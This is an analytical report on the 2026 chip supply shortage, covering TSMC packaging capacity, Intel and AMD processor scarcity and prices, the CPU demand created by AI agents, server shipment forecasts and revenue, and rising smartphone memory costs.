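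In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relayed an estimate by institutional investors that packaging firms would add 50,000–60,000 wafers a month to TSMC's 120,000–140,000. The total would approach 200,000, and the gap between supply and demand would halve by the end of the year. But the two ranges add up to 170,000–200,000, so that total is near the top, and it may count some wafers twice. Zeng wrote that ASE's growth came mainly from the on-substrate step and from testing dies. If TSMC does the chip-on-wafer step and ASE finishes the same modules, adding their capacities overstates how many packages they can make.

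Intel offers a different technique, EMIB, which replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges inside the substrate, placed only where two chips meet. A package can therefore grow without using more of an interposer wafer. Amazon and Google were adopting EMIB to varying degrees by March. SPIL's FOEB also uses small bridges. TrendForce said both techniques were becoming more widely used and that Intel was benefiting from its factories in the United States.

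But EMIB makes the substrate harder to build. Counterpoint warned that Intel's newer version, EMIB-T, would strain substrate capacity further, because its boards are more complex and one faulty part can mean scrapping the whole package. EMIB therefore helps customers who lack CoWoS capacity much more than those who lack substrates.

TSMC has not treated Intel's packaging as much of a threat. Wei said in July that he welcomed it, since a GPU that Intel packages can still contain dies from TSMC, which earns most of its money from wafers.

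Older fabs can help by making interposers, which need no advanced transistors. Liang (2026), in *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging*, described interposers as a fast-growing market for the owners of these fabs. In October the American foundry GlobalFoundries agreed to make silicon interposers for TSMC in Malta, New York, under a five-year, $2 billion deal, but volume production will not begin until the first half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*.

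TSMC's longer-term plan for very large packages is CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel that wastes less space at the edges. TrendForce expected pilot production in mid-2027 and named NVIDIA's Feynman, due in 2028 or 2029, as the likely first user. Counterpoint thought Feynman would probably stay on CoWoS in 2028 because CoPoS was taking longer to develop. Either way, CoPoS will not relieve the shortage of 2026 and 2027.

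### Whether wafers or packaging held back more chips

In March, SemiAnalysis called CoWoS "tight but easing" and 3nm wafers the main constraint. TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make. But in April, TrendForce expected the severe packaging shortage to ease only slightly by 2027. In July, Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth."

Wei knows TSMC's order book better than any analyst, and the admission was unflattering to the company, though it was also a convenient reply to a question about competition from Intel. Both accounts could have been right when they were given. Output of 3nm wafers grew by up to 35% between early 2026 and the second quarter, and every extra wafer of GPUs needs packaging, so easing the wafer shortage would have lengthened the queue for packaging. Wei also mentioned a shortage of the machines that test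 finished chips, and said TSMC moves money between wafer production and packaging depending on which is the bottleneck.

There is no official figure for the wafer shortage. On the July call, a Deutsche Bank analyst said the market assumed demand for 3nm and newer processes was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei replied only that the gap was "very big." If the market's assumption were right, TSMC could meet 67–77% of demand, which would be a slightly worse shortfall than the SK chairman's estimate for memory wafers.

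TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, partly because machine prices rose, according to Wei. Packaging, testing, masks and other items account for 10% to 20% of the new budget, or at most about $13 billion.

In October, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reported record third-quarter earnings for TSMC. The company's operating margin was 58.7%, about the same as in the first quarter, while SK Hynix's had kept rising. TSMC also announced another 3nm fab in Tainan, for the first half of 2028, and moved the start of 3nm production in Arizona to the third quarter of 2027. According to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, it expected to more than double its yearly 2nm capacity in 2027. The added capacity should draw more phone chips away from 3nm.

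Customers were still raising their forecasts as TSMC expanded capacity. Wei said the gap between supply and demand remained large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, Yicai reported.

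## The processor shortage at Intel and AMD

Buyers of ordinary processors faced much longer waits in 2026 but only modest price increases. Intel and AMD raised prices by roughly 10–20% in the spring, while contract prices for conventional DRAM were tripling. By the autumn, server processors were still scarce, but PC makers had begun to cut processor orders because memory had become so expensive.

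### How the shortage spread

Intel was already short of capacity in October 2025. Its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said that "supply has tightened materially," mainly on two older manufacturing processes, Intel 10 and Intel 7, according to CRN Asia's *Intel warns of CPU shortage as it reports ‘improved execution’*. The company had been unable to meet all demand for either server or PC chips that summer.

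Intel uses its Intel 7 process to make the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon, its server processors, and Raptor Lake, its 2022 range of PC processors. Both Xeon and Raptor Lake ran short. In February 2026, Reuters reported waits of up to six months in China. These were for the two Xeon generations, which Intel was rationing, according to RTÉ. Customers were waiting eight to ten weeks for some AMD products. In mid-April, DIGITIMES's sources named Raptor Lake as the scarcest PC range.

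In late March, Nikkei Asia reported that average processor lead times had risen from one or two weeks to between eight and twelve. Wallstreetcn's *CPU Shortage Looms! Intel and AMD Prices to Rise 10%-15% Starting March* (2026) attributes that average to a single executive at a server manufacturer. The figure is therefore better evidence about that company's purchases than about the whole market, and it isn't specific to PC makers. By the end of February, HP and Dell had noticed that they were receiving far fewer processors than they needed.

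Another executive told Nikkei Asia that the number of general servers might grow by nearly 15% in 2026, while Intel's capacity was growing by a single-digit percentage. At 5% growth, Intel would fall about 9% short of demand, and after three months its unfilled orders would equal little more than a week of output. A gap of that size can't add seven weeks or more to the average wait in a few months. Either the real gap was larger or buyers were ordering early, and some certainly were. A distributor told Reuters that Chinese customers had hurried to buy CPUs when memory prices began rising in late 2025, to lock in cheaper memory to go with them.

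DIGITIMES reported that some processors were unavailable at any price, which especially affected makers of industrial PCs. These companies could still get memory by paying extra, but they could not get chips from Intel, which has about 90% of the market for industrial PC processors. Some PC makers had switched to AMD when Intel's cheapest processors ran short in 2025, but by April 2026 AMD's were scarce too.

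An executive at an American company that builds systems with Intel chips had not seen the shortages Intel was describing, according to *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026). The executive suspected that Dell and Supermicro had secured enough processors for ordinary business customers, and contrasted them with the cloud providers, who say, "Yeah I’ll take everything you have, what else you got?"

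### Announced and reported price increases

Intel confirmed that prices were going up but did not say by how much. heise online's *Processor shortage to become acute in the coming months* quotes Intel's statement to Nikkei Asia about "planned pricing updates on select products." The percentages come from customers, suppliers and analysts. The figures for Intel's PC chips are from TrendForce and are repeated in TweakTown's *After swallowing the world's memory and storage supply*. Most of the server figures come from the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper whose report TrendForce summarized on April 22.

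| Chips | Increase | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, PC | About 10% on consumer chips in March, more than 15% on some older laptop chips | Intel confirmed increases, without percentages |
| Intel, server | April 1, size not given | Reported by supply chain sources |
| Intel, second half of 2026 | 8–10% | Market expectation |
| AMD, all CPUs | 10–15% from April | Reported by customers |
| AMD, server | 16–17% in total, in the second and third quarters | Reported by supply chain sources |

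If AMD's two rounds of price increases were equal, each would be about 8% (1.08² = 1.166). Contract manufacturers told the Commercial Times that since March they had been paying 5–10% more for PC processors and 10–20% more for server processors. Kundu's headline, *CPU prices jump 20% since March*, applies the top of the server range to all CPUs.

Intel pointed out that its price increases were much smaller than those for memory, Yang reported. One reason may be that a processor, unlike memory, fits only the circuit boards designed for it. Intel and AMD therefore sell to the same manufacturers year after year, and a company that tripled its prices would push them to design their next products around its rival's processors. Intel had already lost about a third of its share of the server market since 2019. Both companies seem to have preferred rationing processors to raising prices that sharply.

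Retail prices rose more sharply. The price of the Ryzen 5 5600, an older AMD desktop chip that had at times sold for less than €80, had risen to about €112 by the time of heise online's report.

### Why AI agents need ordinary processors

AI agents need much more from CPUs than chatbots do, since GPUs do nearly all the computing when a chatbot answers a question. To fix a bug, for example, an agent's model may write a command to open a file, then a change to the code, then a command to run the tests. The model runs on GPUs, but CPUs carry out each command and return the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. CPUs also move the data and keep thousands of agents' workspaces separate. Training agents by trial and error adds to the load because CPUs have to run the programs the agents practice on.

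On Intel's April 23 earnings call, Zinsner said that training systems had seven or eight GPUs for each CPU, and that systems for inference (running a finished model) "probably" had three or four. For agents, he said, the ratio might be one to one, or "potentially even flip," as quoted in Wccftech's *Intel Just Had One Of Their Biggest Earnings Calls Ever*. MarketBeat reported that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, described a move from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and possibly to parity, and attributed this to feedback from customers.

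A company that buys 100,000 GPUs needs 12,500 CPUs at a CPU-to-GPU ratio of 1:8, 25,000 at 1:4 and 100,000 at 1:1. Moving from 1:8 to 1:1 would increase its CPU orders eightfold even if it bought the same number of GPUs.

Even a small share of agent work would considerably raise the number of CPUs needed. Suppose the company uses half its GPUs for training at a CPU-to-GPU ratio of 1:8, 40% for inference at 1:4 and 10% for agents at 1:1. It would need 6,250 CPUs for training, 10,000 for inference and another 10,000 for agents, although agents use only a quarter as many GPUs as inference.

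### How far the ratio has really moved

Zinsner was comparing three kinds of work and gave no measurements over time. Inside AI servers, the number of CPUs per GPU has about doubled. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a common training server introduced in 2022, has eight GPUs and two CPUs, while the Vera Rubin rack has two GPUs for each CPU. Counterpoint also described a change from four GPUs per CPU to two. Kundu's article states that AI racks have typically had eight GPUs and one CPU and are moving toward 1:1, but the DGX H100 has twice as many CPUs as that starting point.

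The rest of any shift would have to appear in separate servers without GPUs, which can also run an agent's commands. Nobody publishes how many of these servers companies buy for that purpose, but total server sales allow a rough check. TrendForce's forecasts imply about two million AI servers and ten million others in 2026. If each AI server had eight GPUs and each of the others had two CPUs, the world would need about 22 million server CPUs at a CPU-to-GPU ratio of 1:8 in the AI servers, 24 million at 1:4 and 36 million at 1:1. Moving from 1:8 to 1:1 would raise CPU demand by more than 60%, while moving to 1:4 would raise it by only 9%.

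In October, Intel expected the industry's server CPU shipments to grow by more than 30% in both 2026 and 2027, and by more if supply allowed, according to AlphaSense's *Intel Corp Earnings*. Two years of 30% growth would raise shipments by about 69% (1.3² = 1.69), slightly more than a move to parity would. This growth doesn't show that the ratio of CPUs to GPUs is moving toward parity, because the number of GPUs is growing too, and more GPUs need more CPUs even at a fixed ratio. Brady Wang of Counterpoint told Nikkei Asia that demand for general and storage servers had far exceeded earlier forecasts, partly because AI data centers need them as support.

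AMD has begun designing systems with a much higher share of CPUs. Its Helion rack contains up to 144 CPUs and no GPUs, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, called agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud." But the systems builder in Martin's report said its business customers were not yet building data centers for agents that need a CPU for every GPU.

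The direction of the change is well supported, but a one-to-one ratio is still mostly a forecast by companies that sell CPUs. These companies have been raising their market estimates quickly. In May, AMD expected the server CPU market to reach $120 billion by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD posts record first-quarter results, driven by skyrocketing data center CPU demand*. In October, Intel said the market could grow from $40 billion to more than $200 billion in five years, or about 38% a year.

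### Intel's factories

Intel makes most of its processors itself, using several manufacturing processes that aren't readily interchangeable, so an improvement in one does little for customers waiting for chips made on another. The older Xeons and Raptor Lake use Intel 7. The current Xeon 6 server chips mostly use Intel 3, and Panther Lake, the newest laptop range, uses Intel 18A.

Intel makes both PC and server chips on some manufacturing processes, so it can shift production between the two. Mercury Research, a market research firm, said in February that Intel was switching production from PC to server processors, according to heise online. Intel was still moving capacity in April, Tom's Hardware reported. Intel and AMD also favored their more expensive PC chips. Jose Liao, an Asus executive, told Nikkei Asia that this made the supply gap larger for mid-range processors.

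Yang attributes the shift to higher profit margins on server chips, but Intel's accounts for early 2026 don't clearly support this. In the first quarter, its PC group had an operating margin of 33% and its data center group 31%, according to Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026). These margins include research and other costs, so the chips themselves may still have differed in profitability. Even at equal margins, Intel had a strong reason to serve cloud providers, since they could otherwise take their orders to AMD. By the third quarter, the margins were clearly different, at 28% for PCs and 42% for data centers.

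DIGITIMES's sources expected the shortage to ease as the 18A yield improved, and the newspaper reported that Tan had called the yield lower than expected. Six days later Tan told investors that 18A yields were ahead of Intel's internal projections. A yield can be ahead of plan and still low, and Zinsner expected the growing share of 18A chips to reduce Intel's gross margin in the next quarter. A better 18A yield would give PC makers more Panther Lake chips, but the chips they were missing were Raptor Lake, which cost less. DIGITIMES expected many buyers to choose Arrow Lake, the generation between the two. TSMC makes Arrow Lake's main computing die on its 3nm process, so those buyers would be waiting for TSMC's capacity instead of Intel's.

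Intel had expected the shortage to be worst around the end of March. On October 29, Tan said he was "disappointed" that the company still could not meet demand and gave three causes, all affecting server chips. One was the Intel 3 manufacturing process, which needed a higher yield and a shorter production time per wafer. Raising the yield is the quickest way to increase supply, because a fab that goes from 60 to 66 working dies per 100 gets 10% more chips from the same machines.

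Another cause was the industry's shortage of advanced substrates. Xeon 6 uses EMIB, the same packaging that Intel sells to companies that can't get enough CoWoS, so Intel may be competing with its packaging customers for the substrates its own processors need.

The third was an explosion in October at Intel's Fab 28 in Israel, which killed two workers and shut the factory. Intel expected to lose about $300 million in fourth-quarter revenue, nearly all from 10nm server processors. That is less than 4% of the data center revenue it forecast for the quarter.

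In its largest deal of the spring, Intel paid $14.2 billion to buy back a 49% stake in Fab 34, an Irish factory that makes chips on the Intel 4 and Intel 3 processes. The Commercial Times saw this as securing capacity in advance, but the purchase added no machines or capacity, and Intel told investors mainly about the profits it would no longer have to share. New equipment matters more for supply, and in April Intel still planned to spend no more on factories and equipment than in 2025. In July, it said it was "substantially increasing" its investments. It raised at least $20 billion by selling shares in August, and its equipment orders rose by nearly 40% in the third quarter.

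### AMD's place in the queue at TSMC

AMD can increase supply only as fast as TSMC and its packaging suppliers allow. Reuters attributed AMD's shortage to TSMC favoring AI chips, which left limited capacity for CPUs. AMD also has to divide the wafers it gets between CPUs and its own AI chips, the Instinct GPUs.

AMD's current server processors, Turin, use TSMC's 4nm and 3nm processes. The next generation, Venice, uses 2nm, and AMD began selling it in the third quarter. This moves some of AMD's demand off the crowded 3nm lines, though high-end phone chips and AMD's newest GPUs also need 2nm wafers.

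AMD seems to have done well at securing supply. In the third quarter, its server processor sales to cloud providers and to other businesses both more than doubled from a year earlier, according to Kovar. AMD had forecast growth of just over 80%. If its prices rose by the reported 16–17%, selling more chips, more expensive ones or both would account for the remaining growth of more than 70%. These results partly support AMD's statement to Reuters in February that it was confident of meeting demand. When asked in November whether AMD could sell more if it had more components, Su described strong demand and work with suppliers but did not estimate the gap between supply and demand.

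### Results from April to November

Intel reported its first-quarter results on April 23 and AMD on May 5. The first-quarter figures in the table below come from Intel (2026) and AMD (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) and 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). The percentages are changes from a year earlier. Both companies' data center businesses also sell chips other than CPUs, including AMD's GPUs. Intel renamed its PC group during the year, so its two PC figures may not cover the same products.

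| Business | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, data center | $5.1 billion, up 22% | $7.3 billion, up 78% |
| Intel, PC | $7.7 billion, up 1% | $8.1 billion, down 5% |
| AMD, data center | $5.8 billion, up 57% | $8.5 billion, up 97% |
| AMD, PC | $2.9 billion, up 26% | $2.9 billion, up 7% |

Intel said in April that its revenue would have been "meaningfully higher" with more supply, and its accounts support this. Between late December and late March, the value of its stock of finished chips fell by 10%, while that of unfinished chips rose by 15%. Intel also sold some chips that quarter that it had earlier set money aside for in case they went unsold. It still made a net loss of $3.7 billion because of $4.1 billion in restructuring and other charges.

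Higher prices explain much less of Intel's growth than of the memory makers'. Intel's data center revenue rose by about 43% between the first quarter and the third. If higher prices raised revenue by 10–20%, selling more chips or a more expensive mix raised it by a further 19–30%. That mix includes custom chips for other companies, and sales of these grew faster than the rest.

Intel's shares rose by more than 22% in after-hours trading in April, according to Fortune (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record But Falls Short* that they fell by around 16% in October. Intel's profit forecast for the fourth quarter was well below what analysts expected, mainly because the company expected PC revenue to fall by more than 20% from the previous quarter. Tan said that PC makers were cutting their inventories because expensive memory had slowed sales.

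The same PC makers had been urgently asking for processors six months earlier. Some of the orders waiting to be filled in the spring were probably for processors bought ahead of need, and the memory shortage then reduced the number of PCs the companies could sell.

Weak PC demand may free some capacity for servers, but not quickly. Intel can use Raptor Lake wafers to make older Xeons, and its newest server range, Clearwater Forest, uses the same 18A process as Panther Lake. Neither adds to the supply of Xeon 6 chips made on the Intel 3 process. Intel expected data center revenue to grow by around 15% in the fourth quarter despite the explosion, and said the industry could remain short of supply throughout 2027 and into 2028. AMD told investors that its server CPU revenue could double in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

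### Arm-based alternatives

Intel and AMD processors both use x86, an instruction set that determines which programs a chip can run directly. The main alternative comes from Arm, a British company that licenses its designs to other chipmakers. Software for one generally has to be rebuilt or translated for the other, so a buyer can't simply replace an x86 chip with an Arm chip. In 2025, x86 still accounted for about 78% of server processors and more than 85% of PC processors, Wallstreetcn reported.

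All 36 CPUs in a Vera Rubin rack are NVIDIA's own Arm-based Vera chips, so NVIDIA gains CPU sales with every rack it sells. It would have gained them without a shortage, since the CPUs are part of the rack's design. NVIDIA still needs Intel, because it chose Intel's Xeon 6 for a smaller system with eight Rubin GPUs.

Amazon and Google also design Arm-based server processors, Graviton and Axion, and rent them to cloud customers. Each one they install can replace a processor from Intel or AMD. But in April Google signed a multiyear agreement to keep using Intel's Xeon chips, so its own processors evidently don't cover all its needs. Arm itself entered the market in March with a server CPU.

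Liao told Nikkei Asia that Arm chips were in about 30% of Asus's Copilot AI laptops in March, up from about 20% at the end of 2025. Laptops take many months to design, so Asus had probably planned most of these models before the shortage became severe, though it may have built more of them because x86 chips were in short supply. Heise online wrote that Qualcomm, which makes Arm-based laptop processors, could win more business if it could supply chips when Intel and AMD could not. TrendForce reported that customers who could not get Intel-based Chromebooks (simple, cheap laptops) were turning to models with chips from Taiwan's MediaTek.

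Switching to Arm chips does less to ease the shortage in servers. Nvidia's Vera uses TSMC's 3nm process, as do many of the AI chips it serves, and Amazon and Google also depend on TSMC for their Arm processors. A cloud provider that replaces Intel's Xeons with Arm processors avoids Intel's yield problems but needs more wafers from TSMC, which is already turning customers away.

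## The cut in the server shipment forecast

On April 15, 2026, TrendForce forecast that total server shipments would grow by about 13% that year, down from an earlier forecast of nearly 20%. It still expected AI server shipments to grow by about 28%. Suppliers were filling orders for AI servers first, and makers of general servers were waiting for processors, circuit boards and some very cheap chips.

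The cut fell almost entirely on general servers. Its size can be roughly estimated from TrendForce's October 2025 forecast that AI servers would make up 17% of shipments in 2026. With total growth of 13%, makers would ship 113 servers in 2026 for every 100 in 2025. About 19 of them would be AI servers, up from 15, and general servers would rise about 10%, from 85 to 94. If total growth had reached 20% with the same number of AI servers, general servers would have risen by almost 19%. The difference is about 700,000 machines, assuming total shipments of about 12 million in 2026, as TrendForce's figures imply.

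### How a cheap part delays a server

A power management chip has to handle voltages and currents that would destroy the transistors of a 3nm processor. Chipmakers build it with a process called BCD, which puts precise analog circuits, digital logic and sturdy power transistors on the same chip. Much BCD production uses 8-inch (200 mm) wafers, which have less than half the area of the 300 mm wafers used for advanced chips.

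AI servers need more of these chips because they draw far more power. For example, a GPU that draws 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts needs a current of 1,250 amperes. If each power chip supplies 50 amperes, the GPU needs 25 of them, while a 300-watt processor at the same voltage needs eight. Samsung also plans to close S7, one of its 8-inch fabs in South Korea, which will reduce capacity. Samsung presumably has better uses for its staff and money while memory is earning record profits. TrendForce expected lead times for power chips to rise from 21–26 weeks to 35–40 weeks.

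Technicians use the baseboard management controller (BMC) to run a server remotely, even when the rest of the machine is off, and a cloud provider could hardly manage hundreds of thousands of servers without it. Foundries had little spare capacity on the older processes used to make BMCs. Suppliers used the capacity they had for urgent, higher-margin AI orders, and lead times for BMCs rose from 11–16 weeks to 21–26 weeks.

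Circuit boards and CPUs took much longer, nearly a year. Intel had quoted some Chinese customers six months for CPUs, so TrendForce may have meant the scarcest models.

Suppose a manufacturer plans to assemble a batch of servers in week 52. It orders the CPUs and circuit boards immediately. It expects power chips to take 26 weeks to arrive and BMCs 16, so it orders the power chips in week 26 and the BMCs in week 36. By the time it places those orders, delivery times have grown to 40 weeks for power chips and 26 for BMCs. The BMCs arrive in week 62 and the power chips in week 66, so the servers ship 14 weeks late even though the expensive CPUs came on time. Getting the BMCs sooner would not help, because the power chips would still be missing.

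If the manufacturer had ordered everything on the first day, the power chips would have arrived in week 40 and delayed nothing. Longer waits for cheap parts therefore cause most of their delays before buyers adjust by ordering earlier, which they can easily afford to do. A one-year wait for a processor is much harder to plan around.

Later accounts of the shortage fit this. DIGITIMES blamed weak shipments in the second and third quarters on memory, CPUs and the substrates under large chips. The big server vendors named DRAM, NAND flash, CPUs and hard drives as the main limits, according to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). Neither list includes power chips or BMCs, which probably delayed some servers in the spring but don't seem to have been the main limit on shipments over the year. TrendForce's release did not mention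 memory.

### How the forecast moved

TrendForce's April forecast was almost the same as its January 20 forecast, which expected total server shipments to grow by 12.8% and AI server shipments by more than 28%. In January, TrendForce expected cloud providers to replace general servers from the investment boom of 2019–2021, and Google and Microsoft to buy more general servers to handle traffic from their AI services.

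The forecast rose toward 20% in the next twelve weeks, but TrendForce does not seem to have announced this. On March 19, TrendForce described "extreme demand versus severe component bottlenecks" in a summary of its subscriber bulletin but gave no public growth figure. Readers who followed only the free releases saw forecasts of 12.8% in January and 13% in April, and learned of the higher forecast only when TrendForce cut it.

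Others still expected growth of nearly 20% after the cut. In May, Hsiao's *Global server market and shipments, 2026*, written for DIGITIMES's research arm, forecast growth of 19.2%. In July, Tu's *General-purpose server shipments surge, boosting Taiwanese connector makers* (2026) reported that DIGITIMES still expected more than 19%. By October, IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) put growth for the year at only about 12%.

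| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Growth in total server shipments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | TrendForce | 12.8% |
| Between January 20 and April 15 | TrendForce | Nearly 20%, apparently unannounced |
| April 15 | TrendForce | About 13% |
| May | Hsiao | 19.2% |
| May 21 to June 18 | TrendForce | Raised, without a public figure |
| July 2 | Tu | More than 19% |
| October 9 | IDC | About 12% |

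DIGITIMES forecast nearly 20 million servers, while TrendForce's figures imply about 12 million, so these firms can't all be counting the same machines. Their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals, but a difference of a percentage point or two may come only from what each firm counts.

TrendForce began raising its forecast again five weeks after cutting it. On May 21, it noted that demand for both AI servers and general servers was rising. It announced another increase on June 4, and on June 18 it expected growth "well above initial estimates" because of demand for AI racks.

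AI servers make up too small a share of shipments to explain such a large change. In August, TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) raised expected AI server growth by about three percentage points. AI servers made up roughly 15% of shipments in 2025, so this adds less than half a percentage point to total growth. The rest of the June increase would have to come from general servers, but according to the June 18 bulletin, supply would not ease and general servers would not rebound until 2027.

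The spending forecasts changed far more than the number of AI servers. In January, TrendForce expected the five largest North American cloud providers to raise capital spending by 40% in 2026. By August, it expected an increase of about 90% for the nine largest providers worldwide. The North American five accounted for nearly 90% of the nine providers' spending. Much of the extra money must have gone to more expensive equipment and buildings.

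A shipment forecast combines a guess about what customers want with a guess about what manufacturers can build. The figure near 20% was probably closer to demand and the 13% closer to supply, since TrendForce said the lower figure did not fully reflect demand. TrendForce's 13% in April and DIGITIMES's 19.2% in May differed by about six percentage points, roughly half the growth IDC later expected, so a single forecast is a weak basis for estimating how many server shipments a shortage prevented.

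### What manufacturers shipped

DIGITIMES found that server shipments rose 4% in the first quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter, beating expectations (Hsiao, 2026, *Global server market, 1Q 2026*). Some of the growth came from companies replacing old servers because prices were rising. Hsiao expected shipments to pass five million in the second quarter.

*Global server market, 2Q 2026* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in August that server shipments had grown by 3.8% in the second quarter, less than forecast. The new forecast was that they would grow by 2.8% in the third quarter, to more than five million. Instead, they fell by 0.8% (DIGITIMES, *產銷調查：美系雲端Arm架構新機發力 4Q26全球伺服器將季增5.5%*, 2026). DIGITIMES expected shipments to rise by 5.5% in the fourth quarter, to 4.89 million, the fastest growth of the year (Lee and Li, *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth*, 2026).

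If that forecast holds, manufacturers will ship about 13% more servers in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (1.04 × 1.038 × 0.992 × 1.055 = 1.130). Growth for the full year could differ somewhat, but IDC's estimate of 12% is close. TrendForce's January forecast and its April cut therefore both look about right. DIGITIMES's 19% was much too high, and TrendForce's June increase was probably too large, unless its count includes machines that the others leave out.

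DIGITIMES also seems to have lowered its count of past shipments by about 4%, which is as much as shipments grow in a good quarter. Its August forecast of more than five million servers in the third quarter, up 2.8% from the second, implies that manufacturers shipped at least 4.86 million in the second quarter. Its fourth-quarter forecast implies that they shipped only about 4.67 million in that quarter.

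Large cloud providers fared better than other buyers. In the second quarter, the big American ones bought 11.6% more servers than in the first, while shipments by branded vendors such as Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose customers include ordinary companies, fell by 5.6%. Hsiao attributed the fall partly to tight supply and partly to companies refusing to pay higher server prices. Some of those companies had probably bought early, in the first quarter. In the third quarter, the American cloud providers' purchases fell by 1.3%, and branded vendors' shipments fell by more.

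Inventec, a large maker of server main boards, had warned in July that the supply gaps would widen, according to *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26* (Lee, 2026). A supply chain source told Lee that some companies were reluctant to talk about shortages because they feared their suppliers would send parts elsewhere. The fear is reasonable, because a memory maker that learns a customer has no processors may give that customer's memory to someone who can use it immediately. Public complaints may therefore understate how many machines were waiting for parts.

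DIGITIMES expected new Arm-based servers at American cloud providers to lead the fourth-quarter growth. Those servers are of little use to a company whose software runs on Intel and AMD processors.

### Why revenue grew so much faster

Server vendors' revenue rose by 30.4% from a year earlier in the first quarter, to $122.6 billion, and by 52% in the second. But Stolarski and colleagues found that the number of servers rose by only 15.4% in the second quarter, so average revenue per server rose by about 32% (1.52 ÷ 1.154).

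| Second quarter of 2026 | Average price | Change in price from a year earlier | Change in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with GPUs | About $170,200 | Up 43.6% | Down 10.8% |
| Servers without AI chips | About $13,000 | Up 33.5% | Up 16.7% |

The fall in GPU servers is surprising, since TrendForce expected AI servers to grow by about 28% over the year and suppliers were prioritizing them. TrendForce's figure includes servers with AI chips that cloud providers design themselves, while IDC puts most of these in a separate group, whose revenue more than tripled. Newer GPU servers also tend to be larger and more powerful, so AI servers could have taken a growing share of scarce parts even if their shipments fell. Still, general servers kept growing in the second quarter.

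For an ordinary company, the price increase mattered as much as the wait. A $1 million budget would have bought about 102 servers in the second quarter of 2025, when the average price was roughly $9,800, but about 77 a year later. Vendors blamed memory prices and component rationing for most of the price increase.

Branded vendors' revenue grew quickly even as DIGITIMES counted fewer of their servers. Dell's server revenue rose 165% in the second quarter, to $22.2 billion, because of record orders for AI servers. Many of the new buyers were smaller cloud companies and governments, so Dell's strong sales are poor evidence that ordinary companies were getting the servers they wanted.

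IDC and DIGITIMES disagree about the start of the year. Stolarski and colleagues described a "resumption of unit shipment growth" in the second quarter, which implies that IDC saw little or none in the first. Hsiao, in *Global server market, 4Q 2025*, expected first-quarter shipments to grow by more than 10% from a year earlier, and they exceeded DIGITIMES's expectations. The two firms may record a sale at different times, since a server can leave the factory in March and reach the customer in April. IDC also found that first-quarter revenue from x86 servers fell by 2.9% even though components were getting more expensive, which points to a squeeze on ordinary machines. Seminara and Fernandez concluded that supply, not demand, was limiting growth.

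IDC expected server revenue of $685 billion for all of 2026, up 54% from 2025. With shipments up about 12%, revenue per server would rise about 37%.

TrendForce expected the orders that manufacturers could not fill in 2026 to carry over into 2027, but some may not. Stolarski and colleagues found that buyers were securing servers earlier than usual to avoid higher prices and shortages, so some of the demand in 2026 was for machines that companies would otherwise have ordered later. Data centers were also running short of power and cooling, and even a server with all its power chips can't be used until its building is ready.

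## Smartphone sales and prices

Sales of general servers grew in 2026 despite higher prices, but phone sales fell. IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and shipments to fall by 14%, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). Cheap phones account for most of the drop in shipments.

### Why cheap phones are hit hardest

A cheap phone needs more memory for its price than a flagship does. A typical phone with a wholesale price below $200 has 6 gigabytes of DRAM and 128 gigabytes of storage, according to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026). A flagship at more than four times that price might have 16 gigabytes of DRAM, less than three times as much, and 512 gigabytes of storage, four times as much.

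In the first quarter of 2026, memory made up 43% of the cost of the parts in such a cheap phone. More expensive memory had raised the total cost of the parts by 25% in three months, so memory's share at the end of 2025 must have been about 29%. MacTech (2026) reported that memory's share in Apple's iPhone 17 Pro Max was just over 10% in 2025.

The example below applies those two starting shares to phones with invented prices, then triples the price of memory.

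| | Cheap phone | Expensive phone |
|---|---|---|
| Original selling price | $120 | $1,200 |
| Memory | $29 | $50 |
| Other parts | $71 | $450 |
| All parts after memory triples | $158 | $600 |
| Rise in parts cost | 58% | 20% |
| Price that covers the increase | $178 (up 48%) | $1,300 (up 8%) |

The parts for the cheap phone now cost $38 more than the phone used to sell for. The maker of the expensive phone could keep the price the same and still have $600 per phone for development, marketing, retailers and profit.

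Many expensive Android phones fared worse than the iPhone because they often have more memory. In the second quarter, parts for premium phones cost nearly 50% more than a year earlier, compared with 52% more for mid-range phones and 70% more for cheap ones, according to Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026). DRAM had overtaken the processor as the most expensive part of a premium phone.

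Memory then made up 40% of the parts cost for a mid-range phone and 43% for a cheap one. Counterpoint estimated that phone memory prices rose more than 80% in the second quarter, which would have raised the cheap phone's share to about 58%. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) gives a higher share for low-end phones, over 65%.

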